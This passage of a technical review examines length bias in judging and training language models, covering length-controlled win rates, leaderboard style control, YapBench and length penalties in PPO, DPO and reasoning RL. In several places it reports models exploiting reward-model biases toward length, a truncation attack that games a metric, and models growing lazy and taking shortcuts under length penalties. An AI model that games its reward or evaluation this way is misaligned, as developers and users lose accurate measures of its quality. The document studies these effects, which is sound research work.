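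They tested each part by prompting GPT-4 for different kinds of answer and comparing these with its ordinary ones. Pasting the same answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and the result won less than half of its comparisons, so the judge was not simply favoring longer answers. Answers that were illogical, toxic, or full of broad and unrelated details also lost, although their information mass was close to normal. When the prompt asked only for more or less detail, the detailed answers beat the ordinary ones and the ordinary ones beat the concise ones. The experiments show that both parts matter, but they don't test whether the parts add up as the hypothesis requires. Entropy also doesn't distinguish useful facts from true but pointless ones.

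Hu and colleagues propose an alternative to the regression, AdapAlpaca, which matches the length of the baseline answer to that of the tested answer. They had GPT-4 answer the 805 instructions five more times, once in each 200-word band from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words. The judge then compares each tested answer with the reference from the same band. In one example, which asked whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 preferred a rambling answer of nearly 600 words to AlpacaEval's much shorter reference, while human raters preferred the reference. GPT-4 and the humans agreed when the reference was of matching length.

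To check the metrics, they recruited 25 technology industry workers with experience of language models to judge GPT-4's answers against both kinds of reference. For the "enhanced" answers, they used a prompt requesting detail, relevance and logic.

| GPT-4's answers | Human win rate, ordinary reference | Raw | Length-controlled | Human win rate, matched reference | AdapAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
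| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Enhanced | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable, because the length-controlled rate differs from the human votes in the first column, by 24 points for the concise answers. That comparison isn't quite fair, since those voters saw answers of different lengths, while the length-controlled rate estimates the win rate at equal length. The votes on matched references are a better standard. Against them, the length-controlled rate was off by 6, 2 and 10 points, and the raw rate by 14, 10 and 11.

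For two other models, the raw win rate was much closer to human votes than the length-controlled rate was. Concise answers from Llama 3 70B won 7.2% of human votes against matched references, while their raw win rate was 11.1% and their length-controlled rate was 25.7%. For Qwen 1.5 72B, the figures were 8.6%, 13.2% and 31.0%. The short answers probably lost for several reasons, and the regression attributed the losses to their length. This overcorrection inflates the win rates of models that write too little. The truncation attack exploits the same flaw deliberately.

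Another test compared GPT-4's answers in the five length bands with its own ordinary answers. From shortest to longest, the raw win rates were 21%, 47%, 63%, 71% and 67%, and the controlled rates were 44%, 47%, 51%, 54% and 36%. The correction removed most of the trend, as it should if a model's skill doesn't depend on how many words it has been told to write. The last controlled rate is odd, because the judge preferred the longest answers 67% of the time before the regression adjusted for length. Answers of 900 words to simple questions may really be worse, but this test doesn't show by how much.

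Hu and colleagues acknowledge that lengthening or shortening a reference to fit one of AdapAlpaca's bands can change its quality, and that GPT-4 is the only judge and the only baseline. The bands are also wide, so a 10-word answer can be compared with a 190-word one. More fundamentally, matching lengths removes any credit for choosing the right length. A model that answers a yes-or-no question in 700 words is compared with a 700-word reference, so it isn't penalized for its worst mistake, the excess length. The regression has the same flaw. Both methods help developers check whether a gain came from longer answers, but neither measures which model is better for a user to talk to. In Hu and colleagues' test of a 70-billion-parameter model before and after DPO, for example, an 8.3-point gain on AlpacaEval fell to 7.0 points on AdapAlpaca.

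### Does agreement with Chatbot Arena prove the method right?

The main evidence for the length-controlled win rate is that it correlates better with Chatbot Arena than the uncorrected rate does. This evidence is not decisive, because the Arena's own staff found that its votes don't purely measure quality. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (August 2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added the length of answers and the amount of formatting to the Arena's ranking regression. Length had a much larger effect than headers, lists or bold text. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose considerably.

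Other human voters also tend to prefer longer answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that asks users of a chat application to compare two answers during their own conversations. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. As with the attorneys who judged legal answers, part of that preference may be for content rather than length.

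Removing length bias from the judge model's verdicts raised their agreement with Chatbot Arena voters, so the judge's bias was probably stronger than the voters', or at least different from it. If the two biases had been the same, the agreement should have fallen. This supports the correction, but it doesn't show that the corrected ranking is free of length bias, because the Chatbot Arena ranking is itself affected by length bias. A metric could reach a correlation of 1 with Chatbot Arena by reproducing the voters' preference for long answers.

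The Arena has other weaknesses as a standard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some developers tested models there privately and published only selected scores. It also reports that proprietary developers had much better access to Arena data than open-source ones, which made it easier for them to overfit to the Arena. A model tuned on what Arena voters like will rank high there partly because of the tuning.

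A sounder test would vary length deliberately, as Soumik's expansion and truncation pairs do, and check whether adding padding leaves the controlled win rate unchanged and cutting content lowers it. Li and colleagues call their analysis observational because it did not vary length in this way. They note that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better, and they planned randomized trials of the effect of length. AlpacaEval's two verbosity prompts are a step in that direction, but a prompt changes content along with length.

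### Which public leaderboards control for length

Arena, as Chatbot Arena is now called, still maintains a style-controlled ranking of text models. In the 2026 discussion thread *Text style control is out of sync*, a user reported that Gemini 3.5 Flash was missing from the published data, and a member of staff added it by hand. The 2024 method works like AlpacaEval's in that it puts length into the regression that produces the scores, but it measures the difference in another way:

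$$\text{length feature} = \frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}.$$

The same 20-token gap gives a feature of 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. The regression fits one length coefficient for all models, whereas AlpacaEval fits one for each model. A single developer who truncated answers would hardly change the shared coefficient, because it depends on all the votes. However, sharing it assumes that length has the same effect whichever model wrote the answer and whatever the visitor asked.

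Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* gives an example of that assumption failing. In August 2025 the staff noticed that style affected votes on search-assisted answers differently from votes in ordinary chat, and made the plain Bradley-Terry score the default for the search leaderboard while they studied the difference. The entry implies that style control was the default elsewhere. In May 2026 Arena added two more corrections of the same type, one for voters' preference for the answer on the left and one for models that share a developer with the model that wrote the earlier turns. Correcting for position is much safer than correcting for length, because the side of the screen an answer appears on is unrelated to its quality.

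Scale AI's leaderboard, as launched in September 2025, corrected for differences in token count, formatting and loading time. Controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth, and put GPT-5 Chat and Claude Opus 4.1 in a tie at the top. Users also preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI guesses that people take the wait as a sign of thought, but concedes that its regression may have left out some other cause.

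| Leaderboard | Source of verdicts | How length enters the regression | Length coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | GPT-4 Preview | tanh of the standardized difference | one per tested model |
| Arena, text with style control | visitors' votes | difference divided by combined length, alongside formatting | one for all models |
| SEAL Showdown (2025) | users' votes | difference in tokens, alongside formatting and loading time | one for all models |

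Arena has also begun to rank models on evidence other than votes. Its Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026 for models that carry out tasks with tools, uses signals such as whether users download the resulting files, express disapproval or ask for another try. Length can still affect whether users disapprove, but a wordy final message probably helps a model less there than in a vote between two texts.

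### Measuring excess length directly

All of these corrections have to guess how much of an answer's length was useful. YapBench avoids the guess by using only prompts that need almost no length. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, collected 304 of them: 60 empty or unclear messages, to which the best reply is a short request for clarification, 126 factual questions with a one-word or one-phrase answer, and 118 requests for a single line of code. For each prompt they wrote the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and sufficient. A model's score on a prompt is the number of characters beyond that,

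$$\text{YapScore} = \max(0,\; \text{response length} - \text{baseline length}),$$

and its overall YapIndex is the average of its three category medians. To "Who wrote 1984?" the baseline answer is "George Orwell", with 13 characters. A reply of 113 characters that adds the publication date and a plot summary scores 100, even if every word of it is true.

YapIndex doesn't use a judge model, so a judge's bias can't affect the score. Among 76 models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, had the best score, at 23 characters. GPT-5.2 scored 87, mostly because its median reply to unclear messages was 190 characters too long. Newer models were slightly wordier overall, but release date explains only about 4% of the variation (correlation 0.21). Padding seems to depend more on how a developer trained the model than on the model's general ability.

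YapBench doesn't check whether answers are correct, because Borisov and colleagues consider the questions easy for any current model. It also doesn't penalize answers that are too short, because the score never falls below zero. A model that replied "Rome" to every factual question would get a nearly perfect score in that category. The team plans to add a control set of tasks where detail helps, such as teaching or step-by-step instructions. Without one, a model that stops early because it was trained with a heavy length penalty can rank first on YapBench and still be useless for any task that needs a full page.

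## Length penalties in reinforcement learning and in DPO

A length penalty subtracts an amount from each answer's reward in proportion to the answer's length. The reward model stays as it is, and training optimizes

$$R'(x,y) = R(x,y) - \lambda\,|y|$$

instead of R, where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer and λ is the price of a token. In the formula for the optimal policy, the penalty multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{-\lambda|y|/\beta}$. With β = 0.1 and a price of 0.6 points per 100 tokens, 100 extra tokens make an answer about 400 times less likely, unless they also raise its score enough to pay for themselves.

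### One price for five answers

In the five-answer example, the reward model adds 0.6 points per 100 tokens to each answer's true quality. Here are the same answers after four different penalties.

| Answer | Tokens | Quality | No penalty | 0.6 per 100 | 0.85 per 100 | 1.2 per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, short | 100 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| B: A with padding | 300 | 1 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.25 | −0.8 |
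| C: wrong, long | 300 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.0 | −0.75 | −1.8 |
| D: wrong, short | 100 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.0 | −0.25 | −0.6 |
| E: more complete | 300 | 2 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 1.25 | 0.2 |

A length penalty of 0.6 recovers the quality exactly: B ties with A, and E is one point ahead of both. A penalty of 1.2 creates a bias as large as the original, but against length. The short wrong answer D (−0.6) then scores higher than the padded correct answer B (−0.8), and A (0.4) scores higher than the more complete E (0.2).

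The ranking is not very sensitive to errors in the length penalty, since any value between 0.1 and 1.1 puts A above C, B above D and E above A. Training is more sensitive, because a policy responds to the size of a reward gap as well as its direction. With a penalty of 0.5, the padded B leads A by only 0.2 points, but at β = 0.1 that gap multiplies the odds of B against A by about 7.

In practice a developer doesn't have the quality column, since quality is what the reward model is supposed to estimate. If the developer instead sets the penalty from the difference in average scores between long and short answers, it will be too high, because part of that difference comes from E being better. The averages differ by 1.7 points over 200 tokens, which gives a penalty of 0.85 points per 100 tokens. This drops the padded B half a point below A and halves E's lead over A.

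There may be no single correct per-token penalty. Reward models have different scales, so a penalty that works for one can be too small to matter or far too large for another. A linear penalty also assumes that the 50th extra token earns the same bonus as the 500th, but the attorneys who judged legal answers didn't reward length at a fixed rate. A penalty that discourages a 300-token answer to a yes-or-no question also penalizes the steps of a proof. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two more difficulties. The penalty has to be large enough to affect the model's behavior without outweighing the reward for a correct answer, and a single value is impractical because problems need different lengths. The model may also learn to stop early to avoid the penalty instead of solving the problem.

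### Penalties in PPO

Singhal and colleagues tried a length penalty in 2023 as one of several changes to PPO. Their formula was

$$R' = R + \Big(1 - \frac{|y|}{N}\Big)\,\sigma,$$

where N is a length that they didn't want PPO to exceed and σ is a moving average of the standard deviation of the rewards in a batch. The added term is positive for answers shorter than N, zero at N and negative beyond it. The lone σ is nearly the same for every answer, so it makes no difference, and what remains is a linear penalty with a price of σ/N per token. If the rewards had a standard deviation of 1 and N were 200, the price would be 0.5 per 100 tokens. Tying the price to σ takes care of the reward model's scale, though not of the other difficulties.

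On WebGPT and Stack, the reward failed to rise and training didn't converge. Training did converge on RLCD, where answers averaged 72 tokens, compared with 94 for standard PPO and 59 before PPO. Simulated judges preferred the penalized model's answers to standard PPO's only 44% of the time. Singhal and colleagues also tried several variants, such as a penalty that starts only past a threshold, and had similar failures. In general, stricter constraints made training harder.

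Nearly all of the gain in reward on WebGPT came from longer answers, so a length penalty left PPO with little to improve. This explains the failure there, but it fits Stack less well, because about half of the gain on Stack came from something other than length.

They compared the length penalty with three other changes. The first tripled the KL coefficient, from 0.04 to 0.12, to keep the policy closer to the starting model, which they hoped would also keep its answers closer to the starting model's length. The second was reward scaling, which other researchers had used to stabilize PPO. It subtracts a running average from each reward and divides the result by a running standard deviation. The third replaced any answer over a length threshold with a random answer from the same batch, so that PPO never reinforced the long answer. The table gives the average length and the share of comparisons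 won against standard PPO.

| Training | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 100 tokens, 42% | 203 tokens, 42% | 59 tokens, 37% |
| Standard PPO | 230 tokens, 50% | 257 tokens, 50% | 94 tokens, 50% |
| Length penalty | did not converge | did not converge | 72 tokens, 44% |
| Stronger KL term | 120 tokens, 45% | 250 tokens, 45% | 97 tokens, 43% |
| Reward scaling | 128 tokens, 49% | 249 tokens, 46% | 82 tokens, 41% |
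| Long outputs omitted | 127 tokens, 48% | did not converge | did not converge |

On WebGPT, reward scaling cut the average length from 230 tokens to 128, and the judges still picked the shorter answers 49% of the time, which is not a statistically significant difference from 50%. Since the judges may themselves favor length, the extra 100 tokens from standard PPO probably improved the answers very little. On RLCD, by contrast, every change significantly lowered the win rate, and the stronger KL term didn't shorten the answers. On the one dataset where the length penalty worked, it gave the shortest answers and the best win rate of the three changes that trained successfully.

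None of the changes brought answers back to their length before PPO, and all of them lowered the final reward. The share of the gain that came from length also stayed roughly the same. Singhal and colleagues therefore concluded that the reward model was the main source of the problem. Changes to PPO can limit how far it moves in the direction the reward model favors, but they don't change that direction.

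Convergence is less of an obstacle than it was in 2023. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports a GRPO run with a learned reward model in which a linear length penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also became overconfident.

### Length-regularized DPO

DPO has no reward to subtract anything from. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, got around this by putting the penalty into the objective from which Rafailov and colleagues had derived DPO, and following the same steps. The penalized objective is

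$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha\,|y|\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where α is the price of a token and r is still the reward that explains people's choices. The optimal policy is the same as before with r − α|y| in place of r:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y) - \alpha|y|)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

Taking logarithms and solving for r gives

$$r(x,y) = \alpha\,|y| + \beta\big(\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

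The Z(x) terms cancel between two answers to one prompt, as they do in ordinary DPO. Substituting the rest into the Bradley-Terry model gives the length-regularized loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l) + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\Big),$$

with the implicit reward r̂ defined as before. The only change is the last term, the difference in length between winner and loser multiplied by α.

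Park and colleagues' printed formula has a minus sign in front of that term. The sign doesn't follow from the objective, and it would have the opposite effect from the one they describe in their text. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a study from Meta and New York University that used the method for comparison, reports having to reverse the sign.

With the plus sign, the length term accounts for part of a longer answer's win, so the model learns less from pairs that the longer answer won. Each pair's effect on the model is proportional to one minus the σ in the loss. At the start of training every implicit reward is zero, so in ordinary DPO each pair has a weight of 0.5. With α = 0.01, the weight is 0.38 if the winner is 50 tokens longer than the loser and 0.62 if it is 50 tokens shorter. At a gap of 200 tokens, the weights are 0.12 and 0.88.

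The length term depends only on the answers' lengths, not on why the longer one won. It reduces the weight of a pair in which E beats A as much as that of a pair in which B beats A, although E deserved to win and B didn't. If α is too large, the model learns to prefer the short answer even when most annotators chose the long one. Suppose two answers differ by 200 tokens and people choose the longer one 70% of the time. Ordinary DPO would fit this with an implicit reward 0.85 higher for the longer answer. With α = 0.01, the length term alone predicts that the longer answer will win 88% of the time, so the model has to give the longer answer an implicit reward about 1.15 lower than the shorter one's. Whether that removes a bias or overcorrects depends on why people made their choices.

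#### How DPO lengthens answers

Park and colleagues first showed that DPO makes answers longer, since earlier studies of length had looked mainly at reward models and PPO. They trained Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters on two datasets of human preferences, Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues and a set of summaries of Reddit posts, and sampled 256 answers from each model. The preferred answers in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, at 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the dialogues and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries. The DPO models' answers were on average about twice as long as those in the data. Lower values of β, which let the model move further from its starting point, made them longer still.

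DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, so it can't exploit a reward model's mistakes on new text the way PPO does. Park and colleagues suspected that DPO has a similar problem and used the implicit reward to check. On the answers in the preference data, the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length. On the answers that the trained models wrote, length explained 30–46% of the variation in implicit reward. They conclude that the preference for length appears outside the training data, where the data doesn't constrain the implicit reward.

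Part of that correlation may be arithmetic, because an implicit reward adds up over tokens. For a model's own samples, the average implicit reward is β times the KL divergence, which is never negative, so longer samples will tend to have higher implicit rewards even if the model doesn't favor length. The doubling in length doesn't depend on this analysis and is the stronger evidence.

#### What the regularization achieved

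With the length term, the answers were only slightly longer than those of the model before DPO. To measure quality, Park and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each model's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. The regularized models won slightly more often than ordinary DPO on the dialogues and slightly less often on the summaries, but neither difference was statistically significant. Since GPT-4 tends to favor longer answers, getting a similar win rate with much shorter ones is a good result.

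They also compared models whose answers had the same average length. An ordinary DPO model with β = 0.5 and regularized models with lower β wrote answers of about equal length, but the regularized models' win rates were higher by close to 20% on the dialogues and 15% on the summaries. The paper emphasizes this result. However, the β = 0.5 model writes short answers because the KL penalty barely lets it change, so it hasn't learned much. The comparison shows that a length term is a better way to keep answers short than a strong KL penalty, but not that adding the term to a well-tuned DPO model raises the win rate by 20%.

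On the dialogues, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of the answers within the first tenth of an epoch (one pass through the data). Its win rate peaked there, while length and KL divergence kept rising. The regularized model's answers grew little in that time, and the model improved steadily through two epochs. At the end it had a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, answers almost half as long, and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues think that ordinary DPO learns length first because it is an easy feature, gains from a judge that favors longer answers, and then never learns the harder features.

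These experiments used one small model and two datasets. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* provides a rough check at a larger scale, with Llama 2 70B and GPT-4 as the judge on AlpacaEval 2.0. With α = 0.01, answers fell from 211 words under ordinary DPO to 204, and the length-controlled win rate fell from 13.1% to 11.3%. With α = 0.1, answers averaged 187 words and the length-controlled win rate was 13.6%, while the raw rate fell from 8.6% to 8.0%. Park and colleagues also got shorter answers of about the same quality, but the α that worked for their dialogue model was one tenth as large. The right α apparently doesn't transfer between models and datasets.

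### Shortening reasoning once the answer is right

Since 2025, much of the work on length penalties has been about reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before giving a final answer. Developers train them on problems in mathematics, logic or code with a rule-based checker instead of a reward model. As *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out, the checker gives a correct answer the same reward whether it took 50 tokens or 2,000. The checker therefore has no length bias, but reasoning still tends to grow during training. Developers add a length penalty because long reasoning is slow and expensive.

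The checker gives them something that the developer of a chatbot doesn't have, a reliable signal of correctness. The penalty can therefore depend on it. A simple version, which *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes as common, is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - \gamma\,|y| & \text{if the answer is correct,} \\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

As long as γ|y| is less than 1, no wrong answer can outscore a correct one. With γ at 0.2 per 100 tokens, A scores 0.8, B and E both score 0.4, and C and D score 0. The short wrong answer no longer beats the padded correct one, as it did with a flat penalty of 1.2. But A still beats E, which is more complete, because the checker counts both as correct and doesn't measure completeness. This is acceptable when a problem has one final answer and nobody reads the reasoning, but for an explanation that somebody will read, it's the same overcorrection as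 before.

#### Why an early penalty fails

Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, is one of the best-documented cases of a developer training a model with a length penalty. Its formula compares the answers to one prompt with each other. For each prompt, the training samples several answers, and each gets

$$\lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{l_i - l_{\min}}{l_{\max} - l_{\min}},$$

where l_i is its length and l_min and l_max are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. The shortest answer gets +0.5 and the longest −0.5. A correct answer receives this amount in addition to its ordinary reward. A wrong one receives it only if it is negative, so a wrong answer can lose points for length but can't gain any for brevity. The Kimi team added the penalty in a later stage, after ordinary reinforcement learning, because using it early could harm training.

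Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Shorten After You're Right*, tested applying the penalty from the start of training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles, and its answers quickly became very short while its accuracy became unstable or fell. A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model gets a hard puzzle wrong four times, using 100, 400, 700 and 1,000 tokens. The formula gives these answers 0, 0, −0.17 and −0.5. The longest attempt gets the worst score, even though it may have been the closest to a solution, and a model that can't yet solve the puzzle has no correct answers whose rewards could offset the penalty. The model learns to write short answers and stops sampling the long attempts from which it could have learned to solve the puzzle.

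Their own method, Short-RL, puts three conditions on the penalty:

- It applies only to correct answers, and it takes l_min and l_max from the correct answers alone. Wrong answers get no length term at all.
- It applies only to correct answers that are more than a set number of tokens longer than the shortest correct one. On the logic puzzles the allowance was 200 tokens. Everything inside it gets the full 0.5.
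- It applies only while the model's accuracy on the current batch is within 5 percentage points of its best so far. If accuracy drops further, the penalty switches off until it recovers.

If the correct answers to a prompt have 500, 650 and 1,000 tokens, the first two get 0.5 and the third gets −0.5. The reward drops abruptly at the end of the allowance, from 0.5 for an answer with 700 tokens to about 0.1 for one with 701.

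Yuan and colleagues compared this with ordinary training and three other penalties on logic puzzles and mathematics. The mathematics columns below are for one of the three training pipelines they tried, with accuracy averaged over five benchmarks.

| Reward | Logic: accuracy | Logic: final length | Math: accuracy | Math: final length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 79% | 2,632 | 47.2% | 3,072 |
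| Kimi's penalty, added afterwards | 82% | 763 | 46.8% | 1,678 |
| Arora and Zanette's penalty | 68% | 843 | 35.5% | 1,537 |
| ThinkPrune (strict token limit) | 76% | 793 | 45.8% | 1,621 |
| Short-RL | 93% | 535 | 48.0% | 1,700 |

On the puzzles, Short-RL gave the most accurate and the shortest answers. On mathematics, its lead in accuracy is too small to mean much, since one extra correct answer on a 30-problem benchmark accounts for most of the difference from ordinary training. But the model's reasoning got about 45% shorter with no visible loss of accuracy. Short-RL also saves tokens during training, because the penalty applies while the model is still learning. Averaged over training on the puzzles, answers had 889 tokens instead of 1,477. Kimi's penalty is added after the first stage, so it can't save the tokens used in that stage.

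Restricting the penalty to correct answers isn't enough to make it safe. Arora and Zanette's method also penalizes only correct answers, and it lost 11 or 12 points of accuracy in both columns. When Yuan and colleagues removed conditions from their method, the correct-only rule prevented the worst collapse, but the other two conditions made training more stable. Removing the allowance of extra tokens produced the shortest answers and lowered accuracy. Accuracy also fell when the penalty stayed on regardless of how accurate the model was. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* leaves open why correct-only penalties resist collapse and when they might still be unstable.

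Other researchers dispute how much the design of the penalty matters. *DLER* (2025) uses perhaps the crudest one, cutting off any answer at a fixed length, and attributes the poor accuracy in earlier studies to inadequate optimization techniques. It reports that with better techniques, this penalty achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and length than more complicated ones had. That is hard to reconcile with the results in the table, where Yuan and colleagues tested competing rewards in similar training setups and got accuracies from 35.5% to 48.0% on the same benchmarks. But they chose the settings for the rival methods themselves, so their comparison doesn't settle the question.

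Some of the shortening attributed to the length reward may also have other causes. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) notes that reasoning length often rises and then falls during reinforcement learning, and that models trained with short context windows may write shorter answers whatever the reward is. This objection applies less to the puzzle experiment than to most, because the run without a penalty ended with answers of 2,632 tokens.

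#### Different prices for different prompts

A reasoning model has to handle easy and hard problems, so one price per token is an even worse fit here than it is for a chatbot. Arora and Zanette set the price by prompt. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) gives their formula for a correct answer's reward as

$$1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{|y| - \text{mean}(x)}{\text{std}(x)}\right),$$

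where the mean and standard deviation are those of correct answers to the same prompt during training. A 2,500-token solution to a problem that usually takes 2,000, with a standard deviation of 500, gets the same penalty as a 250-token solution to one that usually takes 200, with a standard deviation of 50. A hard problem doesn't cost the model anything just for being hard.

*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) rejects this kind of standardizing because it makes the reward less sensitive to answer length. It instead uses a bonus that shrinks as answers grow, 1 + α/|y|^γ. With α = 100 and γ = 1 (values chosen for easy arithmetic), lengthening an answer from 100 to 200 tokens lowers the bonus by 0.5, while going from 2,000 to 2,100 lowers it by about 0.002. This puts strong pressure on short answers to get shorter but almost none on long ones. The risk is that a model has little incentive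 to shorten a 2,000-token answer even if the question is easy and the answer is padded. According to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), DAPO, a 2025 training method, does the opposite, applying no penalty up to a set length and an increasing penalty beyond it.

Some methods adjust the weight of the length penalty during training. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) raises or lowers it according to the model's performance, and reports answers less than half as long with comparable accuracy, whereas a fixed penalty could make training collapse. *LEASH* (2026) sets a target length, raising the penalty when answers exceed it and lowering it when they are shorter. It shortened reasoning by 60% on average, with competitive performance on mathematics, code and instruction following. These methods require choosing a target instead of a penalty weight.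 Accuracy is the better target where a checker exists, since a target length is another guess at how long answers should be.

#### Beyond checkable problems

Short-RL depends heavily on its correctness checker. Yuan and colleagues warn that creative writing and dialogue may have no clearly correct answer, and therefore no shortest correct answer to measure from. If the checker is noisy, the penalty will also reward short answers that are wrong. A developer could replace the checker with a threshold on a reward model's score, but if the reward model has a length bias, long answers would pass more easily than short ones.

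*Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) tried a linear length penalty on yes-or-no questions about stories. The paper considers the penalty suitable for shortening reasoning on that task, but predicts that it would be hard to balance in long-form writing, where the text itself is the product.

Even with a checker, the penalty can have side effects that don't show up in accuracy. The LessWrong post *side effects of length penalty in rl* describes GRPO runs on mathematics with a length penalty, using Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B. The models became more inclined to be lazy and take shortcuts, though the post's authors found nothing too concerning. The models also became more likely to admit in their reasoning that they had used a hint planted in the question, and this improvement was larger when their reasoning shrank more. The effect held even among answers of equal length,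 and the authors don't yet know why it occurs.

### Letting the user set the length

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* disputes the assumption behind all of these penalties, that each answer has a right length and training should find it. A good answer to "Give me information about Coco Gauff" could be a few sentences or several pages long, depending on who is asking and whether they are reading on a phone. The study therefore adds an instruction to the prompt that sets a maximum number of words, and trains the model to obey it.

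Length-Instruction Fine-Tuning (LIFT) builds new preference pairs from old ones by adding length limits to the prompts. Suppose the winner of a pair has 200 words and the loser 120. LIFT makes two new pairs. One has a limit of 210 words, which both answers meet, so the winner stays the winner. The other has a random limit between 120 and 200 words, say 150, which the 200-word answer exceeds, so it becomes the loser. If the original winner was the shorter answer, it wins both new pairs. LIFT drops pairs whose answers differ by fewer than 10 words, then trains with ordinary DPO on the old and new pairs together.

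This method uses the length bias in the data instead of removing it. The study started with 3,200 pairs of human-written answers, of which 2,977 differed enough in length to use. The longer answer won in 64% of those. Each pair that the longer answer won yields two pairs, one with a length limit that the longer answer meets, so it wins, and one with a limit that it exceeds, so it loses. The model can fit both only by taking the limit into account.

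To test this, the study added a length limit to 802 AlpacaEval prompts. The limit was the length of the shortest answer from three strong models of the time (GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large), and that answer was also the opponent. An answer over the limit lost automatically. Otherwise, GPT-4 judged the two answers without seeing the limit. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo broke the limit 49% of the time. The table gives the results for Llama 2 70B. The last column is the win rate divided by the share of answers within the limit.

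| Training | Answers over the limit | Win rate | Win rate among answers within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65.8% | 4.6% | 13% |
| Length-regularized DPO, α = 0.01 | 63.8% | 5.2% | 14% |
| Length-regularized DPO, α = 0.1 | 45.0% | 7.7% | 14% |
| LIFT with DPO | 7.1% | 13.6% | 15% |

LIFT nearly tripled the win rate, but almost all of the gain came from staying within the length limit. The four models won about equally often among answers within the limit, though those answers weren't necessarily to the same prompts. Length-regularized DPO made answers shorter on average, which doesn't ensure that they match a requested length. With the limits at a tenth of their original values, ordinary DPO broke nearly all of them and the regularized model followed a similar trend, while LIFT still broke fewer than 10%.

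Without a length limit in the prompt, LIFT models scored slightly better than DPO models on the ordinary AlpacaEval in some cases and slightly worse in others. The study also used one LIFT model to test the length-controlled win rate. The model's score varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed. If the metric removed the effect of length entirely, the score would have stayed the same, although part of the change could reflect a real difference in quality, since an answer with a tight limit has to leave things out.

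As tested, LIFT covers only maximum lengths in words, stated in one fixed wording, so it doesn't help with "at least 100 words" or "keep it brief". More importantly, the labels are still biased toward length below the limit. When both answers fit, the longer one wins as often as it did in the original data, so training still encourages the model to use all the space allowed. Consistent with this, Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote longer answers when trained with LIFT than with DPO, 161 words on average against 143, while breaking fewer limits. When a user doesn't specify a length, the model still follows what it learned from the original preferences.

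## Reward models trained to separate length from quality

A length penalty adjusts a reward model's scores without changing the model itself. Singhal and colleagues traced most of the length problem to the reward model, so other researchers have tried to fix it there by changing the preference pairs or the loss used in training. Many aim for a disentangled reward model, whose quality score carries as little information about length as possible.

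Studies of these reward models usually report accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which the recorded winner gets the higher score. Accuracy is hard to interpret here because it can fall for two reasons. If the annotators favored long answers as such, a reward model that no longer does so will match their choices less often, even though it has improved. Accuracy will also fall if the reward model no longer gives higher scores to long answers that are better. The length and quality of the answers that a language model writes after training on the scores can help tell these cases apart. A test with known right and wrong answers would help more, but few of the studies included one.

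### Balancing the pairs

If winners are longer than losers on average, the simplest remedy is to discard pairs until the average lengths match. Singhal and colleagues grouped the pairs into 10-token bins by the difference in length between winner and loser. If 400 pairs had a winner about 20 tokens longer than the loser and 250 had a winner about 20 tokens shorter, the researchers would keep a random 250 of the 400.

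They also tried two other changes to the data. Random pairing makes a losing answer the winner over a good answer to a different prompt. The new loser is off-topic, so the reward model has to learn whether an answer fits the prompt. Length is a poor guide in these pairs and may even mislead, since the new winners were originally losers and tend to be a little shorter. The added pairs came to 25% of the original data. The third change kept only about half of the pairs, those on which an earlier reward model had low confidence, because the pairs it learned easily were mostly those that length explains.

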